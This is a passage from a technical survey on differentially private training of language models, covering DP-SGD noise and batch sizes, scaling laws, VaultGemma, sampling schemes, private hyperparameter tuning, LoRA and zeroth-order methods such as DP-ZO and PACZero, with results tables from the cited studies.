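For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 83,700. With σ = 1 and a batch of 1,024, the noise is about 83,700C long and the summed gradient is at most 1,024C long, so the noise is at least about 82 times as long as the gradient. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that many researchers believed this was why private training worked badly for large models.

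Comparing lengths overstates the effect of the noise, however, because the noise is spread over all 7 billion dimensions. Along any single direction, such as that of the summed gradient, the noise is one random draw with standard deviation σC. In the example, σC equals C, while the signal can be as large as 1,024C. The noise is also independent from step to step, so over T steps its total along one direction grows with √T, while a gradient that keeps pointing the same way adds up in proportion to T.

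The remaining noise pushes the weights sideways, which does little harm unless the loss rises steeply in many of those directions. The number of weights therefore matters less than the number of directions that affect the loss.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Earlier results for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl, implied that the error grows with √d in the worst case. The new analysis uses a series of numbers G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on. Gₖ is the greatest length a gradient can still have after the removal of its part in a suitably chosen k-dimensional subspace. If Gₖ shrinks at least as fast as G₀k^(−c) for some c above ½, the excess training loss is at most of the order of

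G₀D · (√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where n is the number of records and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights doesn't appear.

To see whether language models behave this way, they fine-tuned about 7 million weights of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on the film reviews of SST-2. The model reached about 90% accuracy at ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They recorded the gradients from 2,000 steps, found the directions in which the gradients varied most, and trained the model again using only the part of each gradient that lay in the top directions. The noise still covered all 7 million dimensions. With 100 directions, the model did as well as before.

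This is good evidence that most of the noise fell where it did no harm, but it comes from one small model and one task. Fine-tuning a language model isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and the researchers don't regard the experiment as a full validation. The result fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that larger pretrained models gave better results after private fine-tuning, despite the longer noise vector.

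### Why larger batches help

The noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B per coordinate, so doubling the batch size would halve it if σ stayed the same. But a larger batch includes each record more often, which weakens privacy amplification by subsampling, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same.

Up to a point, σ rises more slowly than the batch size, so larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. Beyond that point, σ rises almost in proportion to the batch size and the benefit disappears. This threshold grows roughly with N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps, so large batches are most useful to developers with a lot of data.

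Li and colleagues tested different batch sizes and learning rates by fine-tuning GPT-2 at ε = 3 to turn tables of facts into sentences. With a fixed number of steps, larger batches almost always gave better results but required more computing. With a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger batch means fewer steps, so the learning rate has to rise. The best runs combined large batches with high learning rates and scored about 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. An earlier model trained without privacy scored about 65. Small batches with low learning rates, the usual choice for ordinary fine-tuning, did considerably worse.

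### Scaling laws for private training

Developers of large models use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs, to decide how to split computing power between a bigger model and more training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for DP-SGD in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise.

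Their main quantity is the noise–batch ratio, σ/B, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient when C = 1. They assumed that ε, the amount of data and the batch size affect learning almost entirely through this ratio, so they could train every model with batches of 1,024 and calculate afterwards which combinations of the three would produce the same ratio.

Training a model with M weights for T steps, on batches of B examples with S tokens each, takes about 6·M·B·S·T arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model requires smaller batches or fewer steps. Private training shifts the best balance strongly towards large batches. For 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, while the best non-private model has about 10 billion. A common rule for non-private training is to use 20 tokens per weight. For private training with ε between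 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight.

More computing helps only up to a limit, which depends on ε and the amount of data. The table gives the approximate limits for ε = 4 and the best settings at each limit. A lower loss is better.

| People in the data | Useful computing (operations) | Loss | Weights | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6.65 | 4.6 million | 4,100 |
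| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 | 330 million | 880,000 |

More data can make up for a stricter ε. With 10 million people, the loss falls to 1.66 only at ε = 64, but with 100 million it does so at ε = 4. The ratio is almost the same when going from 100,000 to 1 million people or from 1 million to 10 million, so having ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as a sixteenfold increase in ε.

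The assumption behind these figures isn't entirely accurate. McKenna and colleagues tested the smallest model with different batch sizes at a fixed noise–batch ratio. At medium and high noise, smaller batches unexpectedly gave a lower loss, which the researchers could not fully explain. The figures for the largest datasets also depend on models with fewer than a billion weights.

### VaultGemma

Google used an extended version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, the one-billion-parameter model that Noor and colleagues included in their audit. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the following configuration:

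| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

With a billion weights, the noise at each step is about 19,400C long, while the summed gradient can be up to 517,989C long, about 27 times the length of the noise. Real gradients partly cancel, so their sum is much shorter than this limit. In the earlier example with 7 billion weights, the noise was at least 82 times as long as the summed gradient.

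The large batches made training require a lot of computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, the same amount of computation could train a non-private model with about 50 billion weights.

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages:

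| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

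In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The scores broadly support this, although GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is only partly due to privacy, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data. The gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any one text.

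Google also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and the model never continued with the original text or a close match. The formal guarantee covers only single sequences, so VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that appears in many of them, as Sinha and McKenna point out. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a short document with seven copies, the conversion for repeated records gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.0009.

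### Small datasets and user-level privacy

The scaling laws describe pretraining, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning as an open question. Their results on how noise depends on ε, batch size and data come from the privacy accounting alone, so they also apply to fine-tuning. The advice to use a much smaller model does not apply in the same way, because a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, and larger ones have given better results in private fine-tuning.

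Pretraining also explains why small private datasets can be enough. According to the table of limits, a model trained from scratch on 100,000 people's data at ε = 4 learns very little. Li and colleagues obtained useful models by fine-tuning on tens to hundreds of thousands of examples at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

A small dataset limits how much extra computing can reduce the noise, because a batch can contain at most all N records. Suppose a developer uses every record at each of 100 steps, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise multiplier must be about 14, so the noise in the average gradient is 14C/N per coordinate. This is 0.0014C for 10,000 records and 0.00014C for 100,000. Once every batch includes the whole dataset, the developer can reduce the noise further only by collecting more records, taking fewer steps or accepting a larger ε.

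With user-level privacy, N is the number of people instead of the number of examples. The usual method computes one update from each person's data, clips it and adds noise to the sum of the clipped updates. Someone with 500 emails then has no more influence than someone with one. The drawback is that a dataset with many examples may contain only a few people.

*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divided the SST-2 reviews among 1,000 simulated users and privately fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has about a billion weights. With a fixed clipping threshold, accuracy was 56% at ε = 2, 64% at ε = 4 and 85% at ε = 8. Guessing would give about 50%. In the example-level experiments described earlier, RoBERTa-large reached 93% at ε = 3. The number of users explains only part of the gap, because the models and training methods also differ.

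### Shuffled batches and Poisson sampling

The accounting for DP-SGD usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues described shuffling as the practical method and Poisson sampling as an assumption that simplifies the analysis. Many developers have since trained with shuffled batches but reported the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

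Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that this ε can be far too low. They considered one pass over a dataset in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96. With shuffling, the true ε is above 10.99, almost the same as without shuffling. The limit on how much an attacker's odds can grow therefore rises from a factor of about 7 to about 60,000.

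The difference arises because equal-sized batches can reveal which batch contains a record. Suppose each batch has 100 places, every ordinary record contributes −1 to the sum, and Anna's record contributes +1 if she took part and 0 if her place is blank. Every batch without Anna's place adds up to −100. The batch with her place adds up to −98 if she took part and −99 if she did not. With little noise, an attacker may be able to pick out that batch, so the uncertainty about when Anna's record was used no longer protects her. With Poisson sampling, the other batches contain no information about which ones include her record.

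This is a worst case, and shuffling can even be the better of the two when ε is very large. A developer who shuffles can still give a valid guarantee by calculating ε as if the order were fixed, because shuffling never makes privacy worse. This usually requires more noise for the same ε.

Developers have avoided Poisson sampling because it requires reading records in random order, which is slow for datasets too large for memory, and because it produces batches of varying size. For an expected batch of 1,024, the actual size typically varies by about 32 in either direction. A change in size can force software such as JAX to recompile the training program, and Google's TPU chips need fixed sizes.

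*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple solution to the second problem, truncated Poisson sampling, along with a method for very large datasets. The software reserves slightly more places in each batch than the expected number of records. If too few records arrive, it fills the empty places with blank examples that have no weight. If too many arrive, it drops some, and a small correction to the privacy calculation allows for this. At the same noise level, models trained with Poisson sampling were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. With the correct privacy accounting, Poisson sampling did better at small values of ε.

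The method worked at scale in VaultGemma's training. The chips had room for 524,288 sequences per step, about 6,300 more than the expected number. That margin is almost nine standard deviations, so the software would practically never have had to drop a sequence. The blank examples took up less than 2% of each batch, and Google found no significant slowdown from the sampling.

Other schemes are designed to keep the convenience of shuffling. In balls-and-bins sampling, the software assigns each record to a random batch independently of the others. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* that this is about as easy to implement as shuffling and, in practical settings, protects records about as well as Poisson sampling or better. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) reports that another scheme is less random than Poisson sampling but needs less noise across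 realistic settings.

Random sampling is no longer much of an obstacle to fine-tuning, because the data usually fit in memory and Opacus uses Poisson sampling by default. JAX-Privacy also offers it, along with tools for padding batches. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still shuffle for efficiency. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) say the same of common frameworks for private fine-tuning of language models, including the one by Li and colleagues. Some published ε values for fine-tuned models may therefore be too low.

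### Finding the settings

DP-SGD requires developers to choose a clipping threshold, and it changes the best values of their other settings. Li and colleagues found that a bad combination of settings can leave a model hardly better than an untrained one, while a good combination brings it close to the best known results. This supports Wu and colleagues' premise that private training needs unusual settings.

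The number of tuning runs depends on how the developer searches. Trying every combination of five values for three settings takes 125 runs, while adjusting one setting at a time takes 15. In Mehmood and colleagues' experiments, one run on SST-2 took more than seven hours on five large GPUs. At that rate, 125 runs would take about 38 days, and 15 runs would take less than five days.

Some rules of thumb reduce the search for good settings further. Li and colleagues found that a small clipping threshold, which clips almost every gradient, works best, so the threshold needs little tuning. They also tuned their settings on one text-generation task and reused them for the others. In the scaling-law experiments, the best learning rate was the same for every model size when gradients were clipped but no noise was added, and it fell only gradually as noise increased.

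A simpler rule, raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, has proved less reliable. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh suggested it in 2020, based on experiments with image classifiers. In the GPT-2 experiments, a small batch with a low learning rate did considerably worse than a large batch with a high one, though under the rule they should have done equally well.

### The privacy cost of tuning

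Trial runs on private data also weaken the privacy guarantee, even if the developer publishes only the best model. For example, one person's record might make one learning rate look better than the others, and choosing that rate would then reveal something about the record. Under simple composition, the total ε is the sum of the ε values of all the runs.

Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that the cost can be much lower if the number of runs is random. After each run, with randomly chosen settings, the developer stops with probability γ and releases the best model so far. Let p be the probability that a single run produces a particular model, a the probability that it produces a better one, and b the probability that it produces one at least as good. The probability that the whole search ends with that model is

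γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)a) · (γ + (1 − γ)b)].

If each run satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, one record can change each of p, a and b by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole expression can change by a factor of at most e^(3ε). The search therefore satisfies 3ε-differential privacy however small γ is, whether it takes ten runs on average or a thousand.

DP-SGD has a δ above zero, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke extended the approach with Rényi differential privacy, a more precise way of adding up privacy losses. Their method draws the number of trials at random and releases only the best result. Researchers still use it, for example in *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (2026).

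*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) starts from the accuracy a developer wants and looks for the smallest ε that achieves it. Its method at most doubles the original privacy budget, with no further privacy loss from choosing the settings, including ε itself. The guarantee is "ex-post", meaning that the final ε depends on which model the search releases.

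These methods find a good model, but *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) points out that its settings need not be the best ones, since the model may have won because of a lucky run. A developer who wants to reuse the settings on new data would need a different test.

Mehmood and colleagues examined what happens when developers count the cost of tuning. They ran each existing method once with default settings and the full ε, then tuned it and cut its budget to ε/3, following the result of Liu and Talwar. Their own method, DP-LAC, needs no tuning of its privacy settings. It estimates a starting threshold from a noisy histogram of the users' preferred values and lowers the threshold as the loss on a public validation set falls. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, in percent:

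| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, default settings | 55.8 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| Fixed threshold, tuned at ε/3 | 57.9 | 66.8 | 83.0 |
| Quantile-based threshold, default settings | 55.7 | 62.1 | 82.7 |
| Quantile-based threshold, tuned at ε/3 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 61.5 |
| DP-LAC | 67.7 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| DP-LAC with a fixed starting threshold | 70.5 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Tuning the fixed threshold raised accuracy by at most three points and lowered it at ε = 8. For the quantile-based method, which adjusts the threshold to a chosen percentile of the update lengths, the smaller budget reduced accuracy much more than tuning improved it. DP-LAC beat both methods and did even better without its private estimate of the starting threshold, so its advantage here comes from lowering the threshold during training. DP-LAC also relies on public validation data. A version that measures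 the loss privately scored 55.0% at ε = 2.

Many researchers exclude the privacy loss from tuning when they report ε. Hu and colleagues also do this and say they are following earlier work. A developer can avoid this loss by tuning on similar public data, provided that the best settings for that data also work best on the private data.

### The same ε with different memorisation

Training settings also affect how much a model memorises, even when ε stays the same. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. They kept only the models with at least 90% of the best improvement in performance.

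One experiment tested whether Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on an enlarged version of TOFU could name the genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some models named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned very little. The differences between models grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only sets an upper limit, and the limit here was weak. The enlarged dataset had four times as much text because it included paraphrases, so a fact could appear in at least four examples. An ε of 8 for one example becomes 32 for four. The training also used shuffled batches, so the true ε may have been higher than stated.

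It is less clear why the models differed so much within that limit. Hu and colleagues suggest that the final models may have had different true values of ε, all below the calculated value. They tested this with an attack that estimates a lower bound on ε, but the estimates hardly correlated with memorisation. Another possible reason is that ε and δ describe only one point on a curve. Two training runs can share the point ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶ but offer different protection at other values of δ.

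In the experiments, higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorisation, and the learning rate had the strongest effect. Developers usually make these same changes to improve accuracy. For a fixed amount of computing, however, large batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation than small batches with more steps. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers first decide how accurate the model has to be. Among the settings that reach that accuracy, developers should prefer a low learning rate, and large batches over many steps. In their tests, this procedure consistently found models that memorised less than the most accurate ones.

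## Training fewer parameters or skipping backpropagation

Developers can also reduce the computing resources that private fine-tuning needs. One approach freezes the pretrained weights and runs DP-SGD on a small set of new weights. Another skips the backward pass and computes each update from the model's losses alone.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each pretrained d × p weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

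W + LR.

L has d rows and r columns, and R has r rows and p columns. The rank r is small, for example 4, 16 or 64. In a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million weights, while L and R together have 131,072 when r = 16. The correction starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained model. DP-LoRA runs DP-SGD on L and R and keeps all other weights fixed.

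Per-example gradients shrink in the same proportion. The table compares full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model to LoRA with 20 million trainable parameters, both at 2 bytes per number.

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | 20 million trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one example | 14 GB | 0.04 GB |
| Gradients of 32 examples | 448 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Summed gradient and Adam's two averages | 42 GB | 0.12 GB |
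| The model's weights | 14 GB | 14 GB |

At this size, even the naive method of storing every gradient is practical. But the GPU still has to hold the whole model and the data that pass between its layers, and the backward pass must still carry the error through the frozen layers to reach the early L and R matrices. Ordinary training does three matrix multiplications per layer, and LoRA avoids only the one that forms the gradient of W, so it saves at most about a third of the arithmetic.

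In *DPZero*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much memory and time privacy adds when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with the software of Li and colleagues. Privacy raised memory use by 8% and the time per step by 70% in full fine-tuning, compared with 1% and 28% with LoRA.

*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports the original DP-LoRA experiments, first presented in 2022. RoBERTa-large averaged 90.3% accuracy on four language tasks at ε = 6.7, compared with 93.4% for full fine-tuning without privacy. The training used shuffled batches, but the privacy accounting assumed Poisson sampling, so the true ε may have been higher.

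The gap between full private fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods depends heavily on the settings. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, DP-LoRA averaged 87.2% and full DP-SGD 68.5%, which seemed to confirm that adding noise to every weight does serious damage. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Li and colleagues' settings, full private fine-tuning came within 3 points of the parameter-efficient methods on average.

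LoRA's main benefit is that it saves memory. Later experiments also found that LoRA had no consistent advantage in accuracy. In *DP-SelFT*, full private fine-tuning and DP-LoRA both averaged about 75% with RoBERTa-large at ε = 5. With OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, full fine-tuning averaged 65% and DP-LoRA 58%. This fits the earlier finding that most of the noise in full fine-tuning falls in directions where it does little harm. LoRA removes that noise but also restricts what the model can learn.

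That saving makes very large models feasible. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* describes a run on the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and has to be split across many GPUs. Standard clipping would force the GPUs to exchange the lengths of their parts of each gradient. Instead, each GPU clipped its own part with its own threshold. The task was to summarise chat conversations, with fewer than 15,000 training examples. The scores are for ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries:

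| Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 6.8 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 35.7 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 |

GPT-3 scored 34.2 with four examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Differential privacy at ε = 1 lowered GPT-2-XL's score by 14 points and GPT-3's by fewer than 5.

### Biases, soft prompts and selected layers

Other methods train even fewer parameters. One is bias-only tuning, which trains just the constants, called biases, that many linear layers add to their outputs. The gradient of the biases for one example is the sum of the rows of G, the matrix of output errors, so computing it doesn't require the layer's inputs. The method only works on models that have biases, and Llama models, for example, have none in their linear layers.

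A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors that goes in front of the input text. In 2023, Haonan Duan and colleagues proposed training one with DP-SGD, a method they called PromptDPSGD. For a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 parameters. The vectors enter at the model's first layer, so the backward pass has to run through every layer to reach them.

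Reparametrized gradient perturbation, a forerunner of DP-LoRA, finds a new low-rank subspace for each weight matrix at every training step. It clips the gradient and adds noise within that subspace, then uses the result to update the full matrix. Yu and colleagues found that it needed 9.1 GB of memory to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, compared with 6.1 GB for DP-LoRA and 27.9 GB for full DP-SGD without ghost clipping. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, slightly below DP-LoRA's.

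*DP-SelFT* instead selects whole layers. The difficulty is that comparing layers on the private data would use up privacy budget, so the method makes the comparison on synthetic data:

1. A commercial language model writes a large number of texts from a generic request, such as "write a movie review".
2. Each private example votes for the synthetic text most similar to it. The software adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the texts with the most votes and labels them by a second noisy vote.
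3. For each candidate set of layers, the software briefly trains a copy of the model on part of the synthetic data and tests it on the rest.
4. The best set of layers then goes through DP fine-tuning on the private data.

The votes use ε = 0.3 of the privacy budget by default. Step 3 uses no more of the budget, by the post-processing property. During this step, the software disturbs each update with the most harmful change of the same size as the noise expected later, so that it selects layers that can tolerate noise. On MNLI with RoBERTa-large at ε = 1, selection under these worst-case disturbances led to 77.0% accuracy, compared with 67.1% under random noise.

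At a total ε of 5, the method averaged about 76% accuracy with RoBERTa-large and 67% with OPT-350M, compared with about 75% and 65% for the best of the other methods. The tests used only 1,024 private examples and models with at most about 355 million parameters. The default settings include 300 training steps without DP before the private stage, and the privacy guarantee holds only if those steps don't use private records. Selecting layers adds computing time because every candidate set needs its own trial run.

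### Estimating a step from two forward passes

All these methods still run a backward pass. Zeroth-order optimisation avoids it by testing how the loss changes when the weights move slightly in a random direction. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, and Zhang and colleagues independently developed private versions, called DP-ZO and DPZero. The two algorithms are almost identical. One step works as follows:

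1. Draw a random direction z, with one number for each weight.
2. Compute each example's loss with the weights moved a small distance φ along z, and again with the weights moved the same distance the other way.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2φ. The result is the slope of that example's loss along z.
4. Clip each slope to the range from −C to C, add the slopes up and add a single random number as noise.
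5. Divide by the batch size and the move the weights along z, against the noisy average slope.

The direction is random and contains no information about the data. The private records affect the step only through one number per example, so the software has no long gradients to clip.

The toy model from the explanation of DP-SGD shows the arithmetic. Its two weights are (1, 1), with C = 1, σ = 1, a batch of four and a learning rate of 0.1. Let z = (1, 0.5) and φ = 0.01. The software then computes the losses at (1.01, 1.005) and (0.99, 0.995):

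| Record | Loss at the first point | Loss at the second point | Slope | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7050 | 0.6950 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8980 | 0.9020 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3975 | 0.4025 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 3.1000 | 2.9000 | 10 | 1 |

The clipped slopes add up to 1.05. If the noise is −0.25, the noisy sum is 0.8 and the average is 0.2. The weights move by −0.1 × 0.2 × (1, 0.5), from (1, 1) to (0.98, 0.99).

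DP-SGD needed two random numbers for this model and would need 7 billion for a model with 7 billion weights, while the zeroth-order method always needs one. But each zeroth-order step can move the weights only along z. In a large model, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a single step makes very little progress.

Zhang and colleagues analysed how much this matters. Their result depends on the effective rank s, which is roughly the total curvature of the loss over all directions divided by the curvature in the most sharply curved one. If only a few directions matter, s is far smaller than the number of weights d. Under standard smoothness conditions, the squared length of the gradient that remains after training is at most of the order of

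√(s · log(1/δ)) / (nε),

apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of d. Here n is the number of records. The bound for ordinary private gradient descent depends on s in the same way, but DPZero needs about s times as many steps to reach it.

This result comes from the single noise value and a low clipping threshold, each of which improves the bound by a factor of about √d. If the software instead added noise to all d coordinates of the estimated gradient and set the threshold for the worst case, the bound would grow in proportion to d even when s is small. A random direction in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so a slope could in principle be √d times as large as the gradient's length. That would require z to point almost exactly along the gradient, which practically never happens, so a much lower threshold rarely clips anything.

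One number per step can still leak private information. When Tang and colleagues ran the method without noise, an attack that guessed whether planted records had been in the training set scored 71 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With enough noise to achieve ε = 1, the score fell to 54.5.

Adding noise to only a single number also makes it practical to use Laplace noise, which gives a guarantee with δ = 0. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries, which can be √d times the gradient's ordinary length for a gradient with d entries. For a single number, the two are the same. At ε = 4 and δ = 0, DP-ZO scored 73.5 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. DP-SGD with Laplace noise scored about 47, barely above the untrained model's 46.

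### Accuracy, memory and steps

Tang and colleagues' main comparison used 1,000 SQuAD examples and LoRA at ε = 1. The scores measure the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones:

| Model | DP-ZO | DP-SGD | Zeroth-order without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 75.3 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 80.3 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 81.3 | 79.5 | 86.4 |
| OPT-13B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
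| OPT-30B | 82.5 | – | 87.0 |
| OPT-66B | 84.1 | – | 87.5 |

The DP-SGD column has gaps because splitting private training across several GPUs takes effort, not because of a limit in the algorithm. Tang and colleagues themselves note that the GPT-3 run needed only 16 GPUs with 32 GB each.

DP-ZO falls behind DP-SGD when there is more training data. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, RoBERTa-base at ε = 3 scored 76% with DP-ZO and 73% with DP-SGD after training on 1,000 examples. With all 104,743 examples, DP-ZO scored 80% and DP-SGD 87%. Zeroth-order training without privacy also scored 80%, while ordinary training scored 89%, so the random directions limited accuracy rather than the privacy noise. Zeroth-order training can also fall behind on harder tasks with little data. With 512 examples per class at ε = 6, DPZero scored 67% on MNLI and full private fine-tuning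 76%.

The memory savings are large. Without a backward pass, the software doesn't have to keep the data passed between layers, and it can recreate z from a short random seed instead of storing it. Tang and colleagues measured the following totals for OPT-2.7B with two examples at a time, in GB:

| Method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, stored gradients | 51.3 | 51.4 | over 80 |
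| DP-SGD, ghost clipping | 32.9 | 39.6 | over 80 |
| DP-SGD, biases only | 12.2 | 21.3 | over 80 |
| DP-LoRA | 11.4 | 18.1 | over 80 |
| DP-ZO, all weights | 11.6 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| DP-ZO with LoRA | 10.3 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

For short texts, DP-LoRA needs hardly more memory than DP-ZO, but the difference grows with text length. These runs kept all the data passed between layers. Discarding some of it and recomputing it during the backward pass reduces memory use considerably. With recomputation and 2-byte numbers, DP-LoRA still needed more than 8 GB at 2,048 tokens, while DP-ZO needed 6.2 GB.

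The main drawback of DP-ZO is its training time. Tang and colleagues trained with it for 75,000 steps of 16 examples, or 1,200 passes over the 1,000 examples. Their DP-SGD runs had 200 steps of 64 examples, or about 13 passes. With OPT-13B, 200 steps of DP-SGD and 10,000 steps of DP-ZO each took about four hours, so the full 75,000 steps would take about 30 hours. In a separate test of run lengths, increasing the steps from 10,000 to 80,000 raised the score only from 81.4 to 82.5.

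Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 steps for DPZero and 1,000 for the methods with a backward pass. Multiplying each method's step count by its time per step on RoBERTa-large gives about 58 minutes for DPZero, 35 for full private fine-tuning and 18 for DP-LoRA. They caution that running times depend on the implementation.

### PACZero and a different kind of privacy

*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines zeroth-order training with PAC privacy, a guarantee about what an attacker can infer about a secret drawn from a known probability distribution. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) The method forms 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and picks one subset at random. The secret is which subset the method picked.

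At each step, the software computes the slope for every record in the pool, averages the slopes within each subset and keeps only the sign of each average. If all 128 signs agree, publishing that sign reveals nothing about which subset is the secret one. If they disagree, the software may flip the secret subset's sign at random before using it. The software then moves the weights a fixed distance along z, in the direction given by the sign.

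The privacy budget limits how much an attacker can learn about the secret subset from everything the training releases, measured as mutual information. With a budget of zero, one version of PACZero always uses the sign that most of the subsets give, whichever subset is secret. An attacker guessing whether a given record was in the secret subset can then be right only half the time.

The table compares this version with two DP methods in full fine-tuning. DP-AggZO, which Ergute Bao and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several random directions in each step (16 in these runs). The SST-2 figures are accuracy in percent, and the SQuAD figures measure word overlap.

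| Method | SST-2, OPT-6.7B | SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD, OPT-6.7B | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPZero, ε = 2 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 78.5 | 88.4 |
| DP-AggZO, ε = 2 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| PACZero, zero information | 91.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 87.8 |
| Zeroth-order without privacy | 93.6 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 89.0 |

PACZero's guarantee covers much less than differential privacy does. Under DP with ε = δ = 0, the model would have the same probability distribution whatever the data, so it could learn nothing from them. PACZero can learn with a budget of zero because it protects only the choice of subset.

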